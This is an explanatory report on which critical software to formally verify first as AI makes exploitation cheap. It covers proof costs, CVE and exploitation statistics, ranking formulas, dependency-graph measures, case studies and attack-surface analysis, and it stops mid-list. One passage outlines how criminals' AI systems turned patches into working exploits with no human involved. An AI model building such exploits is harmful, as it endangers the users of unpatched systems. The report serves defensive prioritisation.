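# Which critical software to verify first as AI makes exploitation cheap

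## Why verification has to be rationed

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. The US National Academies rank it above every other way of gaining confidence in software (*Defense Software for a Contested Future*, 2025). Very little of the software behind hospitals, banks and power grids has such a proof, and the best-known proofs each took experts years. Meanwhile, AI has made it quick and cheap to find flaws in programs and turn them into attacks. Anyone responsible for critical software (software whose failure would interrupt services many people depend on) therefore has to decide which parts to verify first and which to protect in other ways.

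### A function that reads a length field

Suppose a server receives messages that begin with a two-byte number giving the length of the text that follows. A function reads the number and copies that many bytes of text into a 256-byte space in memory. The programmer assumed that nobody would send more, but two bytes can hold any number up to 65,535. If someone sends 5,000 bytes of text and gives that length, the function overwrites whatever the server keeps in the neighbouring memory.

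The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using it. Here, an exploit could be a message whose extra bytes overwrite the address of the server's next instruction with one the attacker chose, so that the server runs the attacker's commands. The function lacks memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory outside what it was given. The Internet Worm of November 1988 used much the same flaw in fingerd, a small program that answered queries about a computer's users. The flaw rarely caused anything worse than a mysterious crash in normal circumstances, according to the National Academies, but a skilled attacker used it to break in.

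A specification states precisely what a program must do or never do. This function's specification might require it to write only within the 256 bytes and to reject any message whose length field exceeds 256 or the number of bytes that arrived. Once the programmer has added the check, the proof is short. If the number in the length field, n, is above 256, the function stops before it copies anything. If n is 256 or less, the copying loop writes at positions 0 to n − 1, which all lie inside the space. The same argument, with the number of bytes that arrived in place of 256, shows that the function never reads past the end of the message. The proof covers all 65,536 possible lengths and every possible text, and a proof checker confirms each step.

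Testing gives a weaker result. A tester who tried lengths of 10, 100 and 200 would have passed the faulty version. Fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs to make it crash, would probably catch this flaw in seconds, but other flaws appear only when several fields take particular values together. Two 32-bit fields have about 18 billion billion combinations, and a fuzzer running a million tests a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all. Good fuzzers do far better than blind trial by choosing their inputs well, but they still check only the inputs they run. Testing can therefore reveal bugs, but ruling them out requires reasoning about all inputs. AI bug-hunting has the same limit, because a stronger model may find a bug next month in a program where today's model found none.

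In 2011, as the National Academies recount, Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to several compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions. They found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers. After about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, they found only a handful, all in a part the proof did not cover.

A patch repairs one flaw after somebody has found it, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. A proof excludes every flaw of the kind that the specification forbids, including those nobody has found, but it excludes no others. If the specification requires a service to read a line of input and execute it, the service can be proved correct and still execute whatever a stranger sends. Every proof also has a trusted base of things it assumes without proving, such as the specification,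 the model of the processor and the proof checker. If the model of the processor leaves out time, an encryption routine can satisfy its specification and still leak its key to someone who measures how long the routine takes to run.

### What makes verification scarce

Proof-writing used to dominate the cost. The blogger astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, puts CompCert's proof at six person-years and that of seL4, a small operating-system core of about 10,000 lines, at 20. The little data there is suggests that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the code:

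effort = 20 person-years × (lines of code / 10,000)²

By that formula, verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 with AI that made the work ten times faster. Verifying the Linux kernel, at about 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years without AI. The formula extrapolates from a single project, so it gives the order of magnitude at best. astrangeattractor thought speed-ups of three to ten times most plausible, but that estimate rests on AI results from 2025 and earlier and is probably too low now for the proofs themselves. AI-written proofs also need computing time, but other shortages are more serious.

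One limit on verification is the need for specifications. Writing one requires knowing what the software is supposed to do, and for old code the people who knew may have left long ago. Specialists also make mistakes in specifications. A 2024 study that astrangeattractor cites found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business. An AI system can draft a specification, but a person who understands the software still has to check that it describes the right thing.

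Every new feature in a verified project can break existing proofs. Often the only people able to repair them are the maintainers, who review changes to an open-source project and release it, and they have little time to spare. In October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, changed their procedures because of a wave of vulnerability reports, many from researchers using AI tools. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), they now accept private reports only for flaws of high or critical severity and send the rest to a public list, where more people can help. Verifying such a project would add proof repairs to its maintainers' workload.

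Finally, users may not switch to verified software. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, yet most applications kept using the unverified OpenSSL. The two offer programmers different functions, so an application would need rewriting to switch. Verification also has a free-rider problem that cheaper proofs do not solve. Everyone who uses a shared library gains from its verification, so no single user has much reason to pay for it.

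### What AI has changed for attackers

The public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assigns a number to each disclosed vulnerability. Its total for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Cornelißen cites another tally, which stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Forecasters had expected a smaller rise. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarised a projection of roughly 66,000 for the year.

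The count is a rough measure of danger. The Linux kernel team was the third-largest source of entries in 2025, and Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, points out that the team assigns CVE numbers to bugs because any of them could be a security bug, though it knows that some are not. Attackers also exploit few of the flaws in the catalogue. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, used records from VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploitation, to count 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4 for every 100 added to the catalogue in the same months, down from 2.7 in late 2023. The rate was about the same for flaws found by AI tools, with 14 exploited out of 1,061.

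Attackers' costs have changed more than these ratios suggest. The first publicly documented case of criminals using AI to build an exploit for a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists, came in May 2026. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, and Google's discovery of it seems to have averted a mass attack. As late as September, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets, but in November it reported one, which its analysts named exploit_agent. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch, infers which flaw the change repairs, drafts an exploit and runs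 it, with no person involved at any stage. Its victims included French media, entertainment and education websites.

So attackers can now use a patch to work out where the flaw is, and defenders have to race to install it as soon as it is released. When two flaws in PaperCut's print servers became public in August, defenders using language models had working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also used AI-built exploits began hitting hundreds of organisations (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Many AI-built exploits still don't work. After the developers of the PHP web language patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them failed.

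Firms that measure the time from disclosure to attack get very different answers, because they count different things:

- VulnCheck measures from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation, for all flaws newly known to be exploited. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of these flaws by the day of publication, a little less than the 29% of 2025.
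- Rapid7 looks at high-severity flaws. In the third quarter of 2026 it found an average of three days, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.
- Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, measures from the patch. xm4ch1ne (2026), in *The find-fix asymmetry*, gives its series as 63 days in 2018–19, five in 2023 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, which means that exploitation typically came before the patch.

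VulnCheck's list includes flaws of every severity, including old ones that attackers start exploiting late, which probably explains its longer delay. For a serious flaw in a system that outsiders can reach, a defender should plan for exploitation within days.

Google's counts show a rise in exploitation. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Otto gives 22 exploited zero-days for August alone, against a monthly average of eight the year before. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 argues that the surge in AI-driven discovery has not carried over into exploitation. He notes that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports the firm tracked, and that people still chose the targets. But the 8% figure stops at September and covers only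 attacks that somebody noticed. Exploitation has largely become easy, even if attackers have so far exploited only a small fraction of what is open to them.

Defenders have meanwhile become slower to patch. Verizon's annual breach study found that the median time to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Patching too quickly is also risky. In a single week of November, Hendrix and Faler list outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and a large bank that may have come from rushed patching. Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that many internet-connected devices cannot be patched at all. These problems make code that needs no emergency repair more valuable. Because there are few experts and a great deal of exposed code, defenders have to decide what to verify first.

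### The ranking rule

The rule used here scores each candidate by the loss that a unit of effort can be expected to prevent:

priority = (chance of exploitation × loss if exploited × share of that risk removed) / effort

The chance of exploitation is the probability that attackers successfully use a flaw in the component within a fixed period, say five years, if nobody treats it. VulnCheck's 1.4% is a crude starting point, because it applies to single flaws and a component may contain many. If 50 flaws become known over the period, and each independently has a 1.4% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers use at least one is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about half. Circumstances can raise or lower this estimate. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sets federal patching deadlines using three factors that affect the chance of exploitation: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether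 attackers already exploit the flaw, and whether they can fully automate the attack. It also considers whether the attack gives partial or total control, which affects the loss.

The loss if exploited includes harm to everyone who depends on the component and to anyone harmed when attackers use it to reach other systems. The share of risk removed, from 0 to 1, is specific to each treatment. If a proof of memory safety would stop 70% of the likely attacks on a component, and half of its users adopt the verified version, the share is 0.35. Effort includes specification, proof, review and upkeep, and is best measured in whatever resource is scarcest, usually expert and maintainer time.

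Take two components, with invented numbers:

| | Image decoder in a messaging app | Command checker at a grid operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of exploitation over five years | 30% | 2% |
| Loss if exploited | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Share of risk removed | 60% | 50% |
| Effort | 40 person-months | 200 person-months |
| Expected loss prevented | $36 million | $50 million |
| Priority, per person-month | $0.9 million | $0.25 million |

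The decoder comes first, although the command checker carries the larger risk and treating it would prevent more loss in total. But a team with exactly 200 person-months and no other candidates can't finish both, so it should choose the command checker and prevent $50 million in losses rather than $36 million. Ranking by the ratio works well when the list is long and each job is small relative to the budget.

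The chance of exploitation and the loss are the hardest terms to estimate. Records of past attacks lag behind what attackers can now do, and the largest losses come from events too rare to leave a useful average. In the example, the order reverses once the command checker's chance of exploitation passes 7.2%, and nobody can tell 2% from 7% with much confidence for a component that attackers have never targeted. Effort and the share removed are easier to estimate, since a pilot project can measure effort and an audit of past flaws can inform the share. It is safer to write the chance and the loss as ranges, and to treat two components as tied when their priority ranges overlap.

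## Listing the candidates, from essential services to the code beneath them

There are two ways to find candidates for the ranking rule. The top-down way is to start with essential services, such as drinking water, and trace each one to the software it runs on. The bottom-up way is to look through code for components that a great many other programs use.

Top-down tracing finds specialised and proprietary software that a count of popular code would miss, and it gives a basis for estimating the loss if that software fails. But it tends to stop at a supplier's product, because buyers rarely know what is inside. Bottom-up counting finds the small shared libraries inside those products, but gives little indication of what would stop working if one failed.

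### Official lists of what matters

In the United States, CISA's *National Critical Functions* lists 55 functions, which the agency defines as so vital that losing them would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. They include distributing electricity, routing internet traffic, and providing positioning and timing signals.

Earlier US lists of critical infrastructure named physical assets, and they worked poorly. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recounts that the National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had entered subway stations individually. A stricter successor held 1,404 assets in 2021, but CISA told auditors that the results were of little use. A list of critical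 software can repeat both mistakes if it has no threshold for entry or lets each contributor decide what counts as one entry.

CISA still uses the functions as its framework in 2026, but the organisation around them has shrunk. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements agencies and companies had used to coordinate since 2006, and directed agencies to pass most of this work to the states. A year later, the policy documents meant to explain the new system had still not appeared, according to the Congressional Research Service.

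A separate US definition deals with software directly. Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 told the standards institute NIST to define critical software. NIST's definition covers any software that has at least one of these attributes, or that directly depends on a component that has one:

- It runs with elevated privilege or manages privileges. (Privilege is what a component may do, and so what an attacker gains by taking it over.)
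- It has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.
- It controls access to data or to operational technology, the computers that run machinery.
- It performs a function critical to trust.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

NIST also named 11 categories to start with: identity and access management; operating systems, hypervisors and containers; web browsers; endpoint security; network control; network protection; network monitoring and configuration; operational monitoring and analysis; remote scanning; remote access and configuration management; and backup and remote storage. NIST left cloud services, boot firmware and industrial control software for later phases.

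The "critical software" label used to determine how soon federal agencies had to collect security attestations from software makers. A 2022 memorandum gave agencies 270 days for critical software and 365 days for other software, according to Crowell & Moring's *Going Hard on Software*. In January 2026 the White House budget office, OMB, withdrew that memorandum and a follow-up, calling the process "unproven and burdensome", as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports. NIST's definition is still a good checklist for spotting dangerous privilege, but it includes every operating system and browser and doesn't rank them, so it gives little help in deciding what to verify first.

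The European Union designates organisations under its NIS2 directive of 2022. Essential entities are mainly large organisations in 11 sectors, including energy, banking, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. "Large" means at least 250 staff, or a turnover above €50 million with a balance sheet above €43 million. Some organisations count whatever their size, such as the registries that run top-level internet domains. Regulators can inspect essential entities without waiting for an incident. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, a deadline most of them missed, and until April 2025 to draw up their lists. A companion directive gave them until July 2026 to identify "critical entities", which automatically count as essential under NIS2. An analyst can use these lists to choose which companies to start tracing from, but they contain no software.

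### Following drinking water down to code

About 50,000 community water systems in the United States perform "Supply Water," one of the 55 functions. A utility has to keep the pipes under pressure and disinfect the water. Storage tanks usually maintain the supply if the pumps stop for a few hours, but people may drink water with the wrong chemical dose before anyone notices, so dosing is the branch to follow first.

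A dosing pump receives commands from a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs machinery by repeatedly reading sensors, computing and setting outputs. Staff watch and adjust it through supervisory software, often on Windows machines, and an engineer may log in from elsewhere through a remote-access tool. The utility can identify the suppliers of these products from its invoices, which might list Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric for the controller and AVEVA or Inductive Automation for the supervisory software.

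A utility tracing the software it depends on can get as far as a controller's model number, but not to the names of the components inside. The controller's firmware, the software built into the device, typically contains a small operating system, a runtime that executes the utility's control program and a network stack that handles incoming packets. Manufacturers often buy these parts from companies their customers have never heard of. In 2020 the security firm JSOF announced 19 flaws in a network stack that Treck, a small company in Ohio, had been selling since the 1990s. Rockwell and Schneider Electric had used it in industrial equipment, and HP had used it in printers. A former partner in Japan sold a branch of the same code as Kasago. There was no public list of customers, so JSOF had to piece together who was affected from many separate clues.

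The proposed remedy is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the components in a product. Each entry normally gives a component's name, version and supplier, and lists the other components that depend on it, meaning those that include or call it. With an SBOM for every controller, a database query would have found Treck's code.

Most open-source applications do not ship with such an inventory, despite US and EU mandates, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. Zorz also notes that an SBOM would not show whether anyone maintains the parts it lists. The US government has since eased its demands. Agencies must still keep inventories of the software and hardware they use, as GovCIO Media's *OMB Memo Rescinds Mandatory Software Security Vetting* reports, but they can now choose whether to ask vendors for an SBOM. For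 agencies that do ask, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) says that a contract for a cloud platform should require an inventory of the production environment as it actually runs, because the code a provider ships can differ from the code it operates.

By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers of digital products to draw up an SBOM from December 2027. They need not publish it, and it has to cover "at least the top-level dependencies", so a controller maker could comply by listing its network stack but not the components inside that stack.

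### Starting from shared code

The best-known bottom-up measure is the criticality score of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Rob Pike, then at Google, devised the formula:

C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

Here Sᵢ is the project's value on signal i, such as its number of contributors. Tᵢ is a threshold above which a larger value has no further effect, and αᵢ is the signal's weight. The logarithms compress large numbers, so going from 10 contributors to 100 counts for about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. OpenSSF's *Criticality Score* lists ten signals with default weights and thresholds. The table applies them to two invented projects, an old image decoder that nobody has updated for two years and a fashionable new web framework.

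| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Decoder: value | Decoder: points | Framework: value | Framework: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 240 | 1.000 | 24 | 0.671 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 24 | −0.671 | 0 | 0 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 3 | 0.326 | 499 | 1.459 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.289 | 10 | 1.000 |
| Commits (code changes) per week | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0.667 |
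| Releases in the last year | 0.5 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 0.500 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 999 | 0.406 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,999 | 0.446 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.500 |
| Dependents | 2 | 500,000 | 49,999 | 1.649 | 99 | 0.702 |
| Total | 8.5 | | | 2.593 | | 6.351 |
| Score | | | | 0.305 | | 0.747 |

For example, the decoder gets 0.326 points (2 × log 4 / log 5,001) for its three contributors. It has about 500 times as many dependents as the framework, but its score is less than half as high. Multiplying its dependents by ten would raise its score by only 0.04. Correcting a typo in its documentation today would raise it by 0.08, because the months since its last update would fall to zero.

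Naveen (2023), in *Understanding and Applying the OpenSSF Criticality Score in Open Source Projects*, acknowledges that the score mainly measures activity and that many critical projects score low, which is a serious fault in a tool for finding neglected code. The rankings also depend a good deal on the weights. When Naveen raised the weight on commit frequency from 1 to 10, the networking tool Consul replaced the monitoring system Prometheus in second place among the projects tested.

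Published scores are also worth checking. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*, which uses the score to choose projects from outside the foundation, omits the negative weight when it adds up the weights in its worked example. It therefore divides by 9.5 instead of 8.5 and gets 0.841, while the formula gives 0.941. OpenSSF's own score for the cloud software Kubernetes, 0.991, matches the formula with 8.5 as the divisor.

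### Counting what organisations run

The Linux Foundation has sponsored three censuses of open-source software, and the first was designed to find neglect. After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, Wheeler and Khakimov (2015), in *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, started from the packages in a basic installation of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and added others that experts considered important. Their risk index gives a package points as follows:

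- 5 points if nobody contributed in the past year, 4 for one to three contributors, 2 if the number is unknown
- up to 3 points for known vulnerabilities, as a sign that attackers can reach the code
- 2 points for being written in C or C++, where memory errors are easy to make
- 2 points for direct exposure to the network, 1 for often processing data that comes from a network, and 1 for code that could help a local user gain privileges
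- 1 point for popularity, and 1 for having no identifiable website

Packages that hold only data lose 3 points. Suppose the invented decoder is written in C, is widely installed, often handles files from the internet and has two known vulnerabilities. It gets 5 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11 points. A JavaScript framework with the same number of vulnerabilities, hundreds of active contributors and direct exposure to the network gets 4, so the order of the two projects has reversed.

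The index still needed human correction. The packages with the highest raw scores included ftp, whois, traceroute and hostname, a small utility that displays or sets a computer's name. Wheeler and Khakimov then reviewed the top of the list by hand, considering how people used each program, and marked eight as especially worrying: bzip2, gzip, expat, zlib, libjpeg, libpng, unzip and mod-gnutls. All but the last decode compressed files, images or structured text. They rated xz Utils, another compression tool, one step lower, as vital. A backdoor was discovered in it nine years later.

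The later censuses measure use. Census II, which the Linux Foundation (2022) released with Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science, used data from commercial scanning firms on the libraries they had found in companies' production applications. Its eight rankings separate JavaScript packages from others, direct use from indirect use, and specific versions from packages as a whole. Together they list 1,833 distinct packages. Census III, published in December 2024, used the same approach on more than 12 million observations from over 10,000 companies.

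Scan data reflects real deployment better than activity on a code-hosting site does. Plate (2022), in *Apples and apples?*, calculated criticality scores for 1,342 of the Census II packages and found an average of 0.45, with a minimum of 0.02. Few came from projects in the score's top 200 for each language, partly because the score can count only open-source dependents, while the census used scans of private applications. Scans also favour older choices, since a company may still run a library it picked years ago.

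### Measuring position in the dependency graph

Counting only direct dependents understates how many applications rely on code deeper in the dependency chain. Suppose 100 applications use library A, and only A directly uses parser B (a parser turns raw input into structured data). B has one direct dependent, but a flaw in it could affect all 100 applications.

PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, deals with this by passing importance along links. Each package starts with a small amount of its own and receives a share from every package that depends on it:

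PR(p) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ PR(q) / (number of dependencies of q)

The sum runs over all packages q that depend on p. In the example, nothing depends on the applications, so each has a rank of 0.15. A has a rank of 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15 = 12.9, and B has a rank of 0.15 + 0.85 × 12.9 = 11.1, so B ranks almost as high as A.

Pfeiffer's *Identifying Critical Projects via PageRank and Truck Factor* used PageRank, which accounts for indirect dependencies, to find the most central packages in collections for Rust, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. Only 0.5% of Java packages depended directly on a library called hamcrest-core, but 34% depended on it through at most two other packages. The paper also used the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose loss would endanger a project. More than half of the 25 most central packages had a truck factor of one. Across 92 projects, PageRank had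 practically no correlation (0.03) with OpenSSF's criticality score.

Truck factors can be misleading because they are based on who wrote most of the code. The Python library `requests` got a factor of one because its founder had written most of the original code, even though a group now maintains it.

### What the counts miss

Popularity is a poor guide to security importance because it doesn't show what the code does with untrusted input. Several of the packages at the top of Pfeiffer's rankings, including JUnit, PHPUnit, Mocha and tap, are tools for testing code. Developers run them on their own machines and seldom include them in the finished product, so a parsing error in JUnit matters far less than one in an image library with a tenth of the users. A malicious release of a testing tool would matter more, because it would run on developers' machines.

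C libraries pose a different problem because dependency counts can miss them. Rust and JavaScript programs declare their dependencies in a file that a counting tool can read, but C programmers have often copied a library's source code straight into their own projects. The copy doesn't appear in any dependency graph, may never be updated, and may have a different name. In September 2023 Google fixed a flaw that attackers were already using and recorded it as a flaw in Chrome. The faulty code was in libwebp, an image library that many other browsers and desktop applications had built in, and their users had no immediate way of knowing that the warning applied to them too.

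OpenSSF tries to make up for missing C dependency data by counting how often other projects mention a name in their commit messages. This works across languages, but as Pfeiffer points out, it overcounts any project whose name is an ordinary word, such as "tasks". Pfeiffer's own graphs cover only dependencies within each package collection, so they omit the Python interpreter that every Python package needs and the C libraries the interpreter uses, such as OpenSSL, SQLite and bzip2. These counts are therefore least reliable for the libraries that the most programs share and where memory errors are most likely. For C code, a review of operating-system packages like the first census is a better starting point, even though that census's data is more than a decade old.

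### Three failures as tests

The lists can be tested by asking whether they would have pointed to software that later failed badly.

Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a missing length check in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted traffic for about two-thirds of web servers. An attacker could send a short message with a false length and get back up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time. NIST's later definition of critical software would have included OpenSSL because it performs a function critical to trust, and any top-down trace of online banking would have reached it. The first census marks it as critical, but that proves little, since Heartbleed prompted the census. Graphs limited to one package collection would have left it out.

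A useful list would have had an entry for the OpenSSL code that parses incoming messages, separate from the rest of the library. Listing OpenSSL as a whole would have left most of the work of deciding which code to verify first. The library had roughly 400,000 lines of code, and the rough formula for proof effort gives 32,000 person-years for a program of that size. The fault was in a few dozen lines that handled a rarely needed feature.

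The Log4Shell vulnerability, disclosed in December 2021, was in Log4j, a Java library that records what a program is doing. Log4j carried out instructions it found in the text it recorded. An attacker could type a suitable string into a login box or a chat window and make a server fetch and run a program from the attacker's machine. Google's Open Source Insights team counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages, about 8% of the main Java collection. Most depended on Log4j through other packages, often through a chain five links long.

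Bottom-up measures would have put Log4j somewhere on a long list. But the preliminary Census II, from February 2020, included two other logging libraries in its ten most-used packages outside JavaScript, but not Log4j. The official definition would have covered Log4j only where critical software included it directly. A reviewer who saw it listed might well have passed over it, because recording text sounds harmless. To see the danger, the reviewer would have had to ask whether strangers could control the text and what the library did with it.

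On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update, with no attacker involved, crashed about 8.5 million computers, stopping flights and disrupting hospitals. The company's security software runs inside the core of Windows with full privileges. The update, which changed the software's detection rules, led it to read a 21st input value when it had received only 20, and the resulting memory error caused the crashes. No bottom-up list could have included the software, since its code is proprietary and other programs do not build on it. NIST's definition covered it, both because of its privileges and because endpoint security is one of the listed categories.

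An official list had included this kind of software three years before the crash, but that made no difference. The government's extended deadline for attestations from makers of critical software had passed six weeks before the crash. But an attestation describes how a company develops software and does not establish that a program running in the core of an operating system checks its inputs. The definition also did not single out the interpreter for detection rules, a small component with full privileges whose input changed far more often than its code.

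Together, the lists would probably have included all three products, but none would have put the faulty component near the top. Prioritizing it requires the later steps of measuring exposure and ranking.

### Merging the two lists

The procedure below works for a country, an industry or a single company. It is easiest for a company, because a company can inventory its own systems.

1. Fix the unit and the threshold before collecting anything. A good unit is the smallest piece of code with its own input and its own job, such as the image decoder within a browser. The threshold should be a stated loss, for instance a day without safe water for 100,000 people.
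2. Trace each service until every branch ends in named code or in a named gap. "Unidentified network stack in the dosing controller" belongs on the list. Nobody can verify it yet, but the entry shows which supplier to ask and what the next contract should demand.
3. Take the top few hundred entries from several bottom-up sources and keep anything that appears in at least one. Census III, PageRank for each package collection and a review of operating-system packages make a reasonable set. Averaging the scores would let high activity elsewhere push a neglected library off the list.
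4. Reconcile the names. Debian ships bzip2's library as libbz2-1.0, and Treck's code also went by Kasago. For code that programmers copied into other products, tools that recognise fragments of a known library in a finished program can find some of the copies.
5. Next to each component, record every service that depends on it and what would happen to that service if it failed. A decompression library used in water, payments and hospitals then carries losses from all three. If a widely used component has no service beside it, find out whether it is a development tool or whether the tracing missed it.
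6. Let people who know the systems add and remove entries, and have them write down why. Wheeler and Khakimov needed this step to get from hostname to zlib.

The overlap between the lists also gives an estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that top-down tracing finds 120 open-source components above the threshold, bottom-up counting finds 200, and 60 are on both lists. Bottom-up counting has then found half of what tracing found. If it finds half of everything, the true total is about 400:

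estimated total = 120 × 200 / 60 = 400

The merged list has 120 + 200 − 60 = 260 entries, so about 140 components are still missing. This estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect a component's chance of appearing on the other. But well-known software tends to appear on both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Proprietary code must be left out of the calculation because bottom-up counting cannot find it. The best available measure of how much proprietary code is missing is the number of named gaps left over from step 2.

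## Measuring what an attacker can reach

The merged list may hold hundreds of components, and many of them have flaws that no outsider can trigger. A program's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can send it data or commands. Reachability is whether input an attacker controls can get to a given piece of code. Measuring both shortens the list and makes the ranking rule's estimate of the chance of exploitation better than a guess.

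### Scoring an attack surface

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known way to put a number on an attack surface. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, count three kinds of resource:

- entry and exit points, the functions that take in data from outside or send data out
- channels, such as network connections
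- untrusted data items, such as files that both the program and an attacker can read or write

Each resource contributes the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed to access it. For a function, damage depends on the privilege it runs with, and effort depends on the login an attacker needs first. These contributions are summed separately for each of the three kinds of resource.

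The team compared two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, each with about 33,000 lines of relevant C code. Courier runs partly as root, the all-powerful account on a Unix machine. Cyrus runs under a special account that can read everybody's mail. The functions score as follows:

| Server | Runs as (damage) | Open to (effort) | Entry and exit points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courier | root (5) | anyone (1) | 56 | 280 |
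| Courier | root (5) | logged-in users (3) | 31 | 52 |
| Courier | the user (3) | logged-in users (3) | 142 | 142 |
| Courier, total | | | 229 | 474 |
| Cyrus | special account (4) | anyone (1) | 40 | 160 |
| Cyrus | special account (4) | anonymous users (1) | 35 | 140 |
| Cyrus | special account (4) | logged-in users (3) | 35 | 47 |
| Cyrus | special account (4) | administrators (4) | 37 | 37 |
| Cyrus, total | | | 147 | 384 |

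The paper gives Courier 522 instead of 474, and elsewhere 239 points instead of 229, so one of its counts is probably a misprint. Courier scores higher on functions either way. It also scores higher on data items (72.1 against 66.5) but lower on channels (2.25 against 3.25), because Cyrus opens an extra port for editing mail filters. An administrator worried about intruders gaining control of the machine would compare the function scores and choose Cyrus.

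To validate the method, the team surveyed 20 expert system administrators and analysed two years of Microsoft's security bulletins. The results support the method's steps, such as using privilege to estimate damage, but do not show that attackers break into the higher-scoring server more often.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. When the team varied them, Courier kept the larger surface under almost every choice because it has many more entry and exit points. But two file-transfer servers with 107 and 109 such points swapped rank depending on how much more heavily the team weighted root privileges than those of an ordinary account. The totals are also too low, because the team had no tool to trace functions that receive outside data indirectly, as many parsers do.

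The metric is meant for comparing similar programs, so it cannot rank a mail server against a dosing controller. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) converts the ratio to a scale from 0 to 1, but two scores are comparable only if damage means the same thing in both programs. For a long list of different kinds of software, the inventory behind the score is more useful than the total because it records who can send data to each entry point and what an attacker gains there.

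### Tracing input to code

Reachability analysis starts from that inventory and works inwards:

1. Mark the untrusted inputs, meaning every function where data from outsiders enters the program. For a library whose callers are unknown, analysts usually count every public function. For a finished application that is far too broad.
2. Build the call graph, a map of which functions call which others. The tool in *CAPE* (2026) leaves out test files, because tests call almost everything and would make the whole program look reachable.
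3. Mark the target. For a known vulnerability, this is the set of functions that the patch changed. For a component that might need verification, it is every function that handles input, since nobody knows yet where the flaws are.
4. Search the graph outwards from the inputs until a path arrives at the target or there are no calls left to follow.
5. Follow the data along each path. A call path shows that the code can run, but an attacker also needs control over the values that matter. Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *SCARVA*, require both a path that an attacker can control and a state of the running program that triggers the flaw.
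6. Discard the component if no path survives, and write down the reason, including any setting it depends on.

Step 3 is often the bottleneck for known flaws because most public advisories name the affected package and versions but do not list the faulty functions in machine-readable form. The Go language's vulnerability database does, which is why several of the studies below use Go.

### How much drops out

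Most of the known vulnerabilities that scanners find in dependencies turn out not to matter to the application in question, but the share varies widely:

- Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, examined 3 million Java packages. About 1.1 million had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies, and 1.2% of those could call the vulnerable code.
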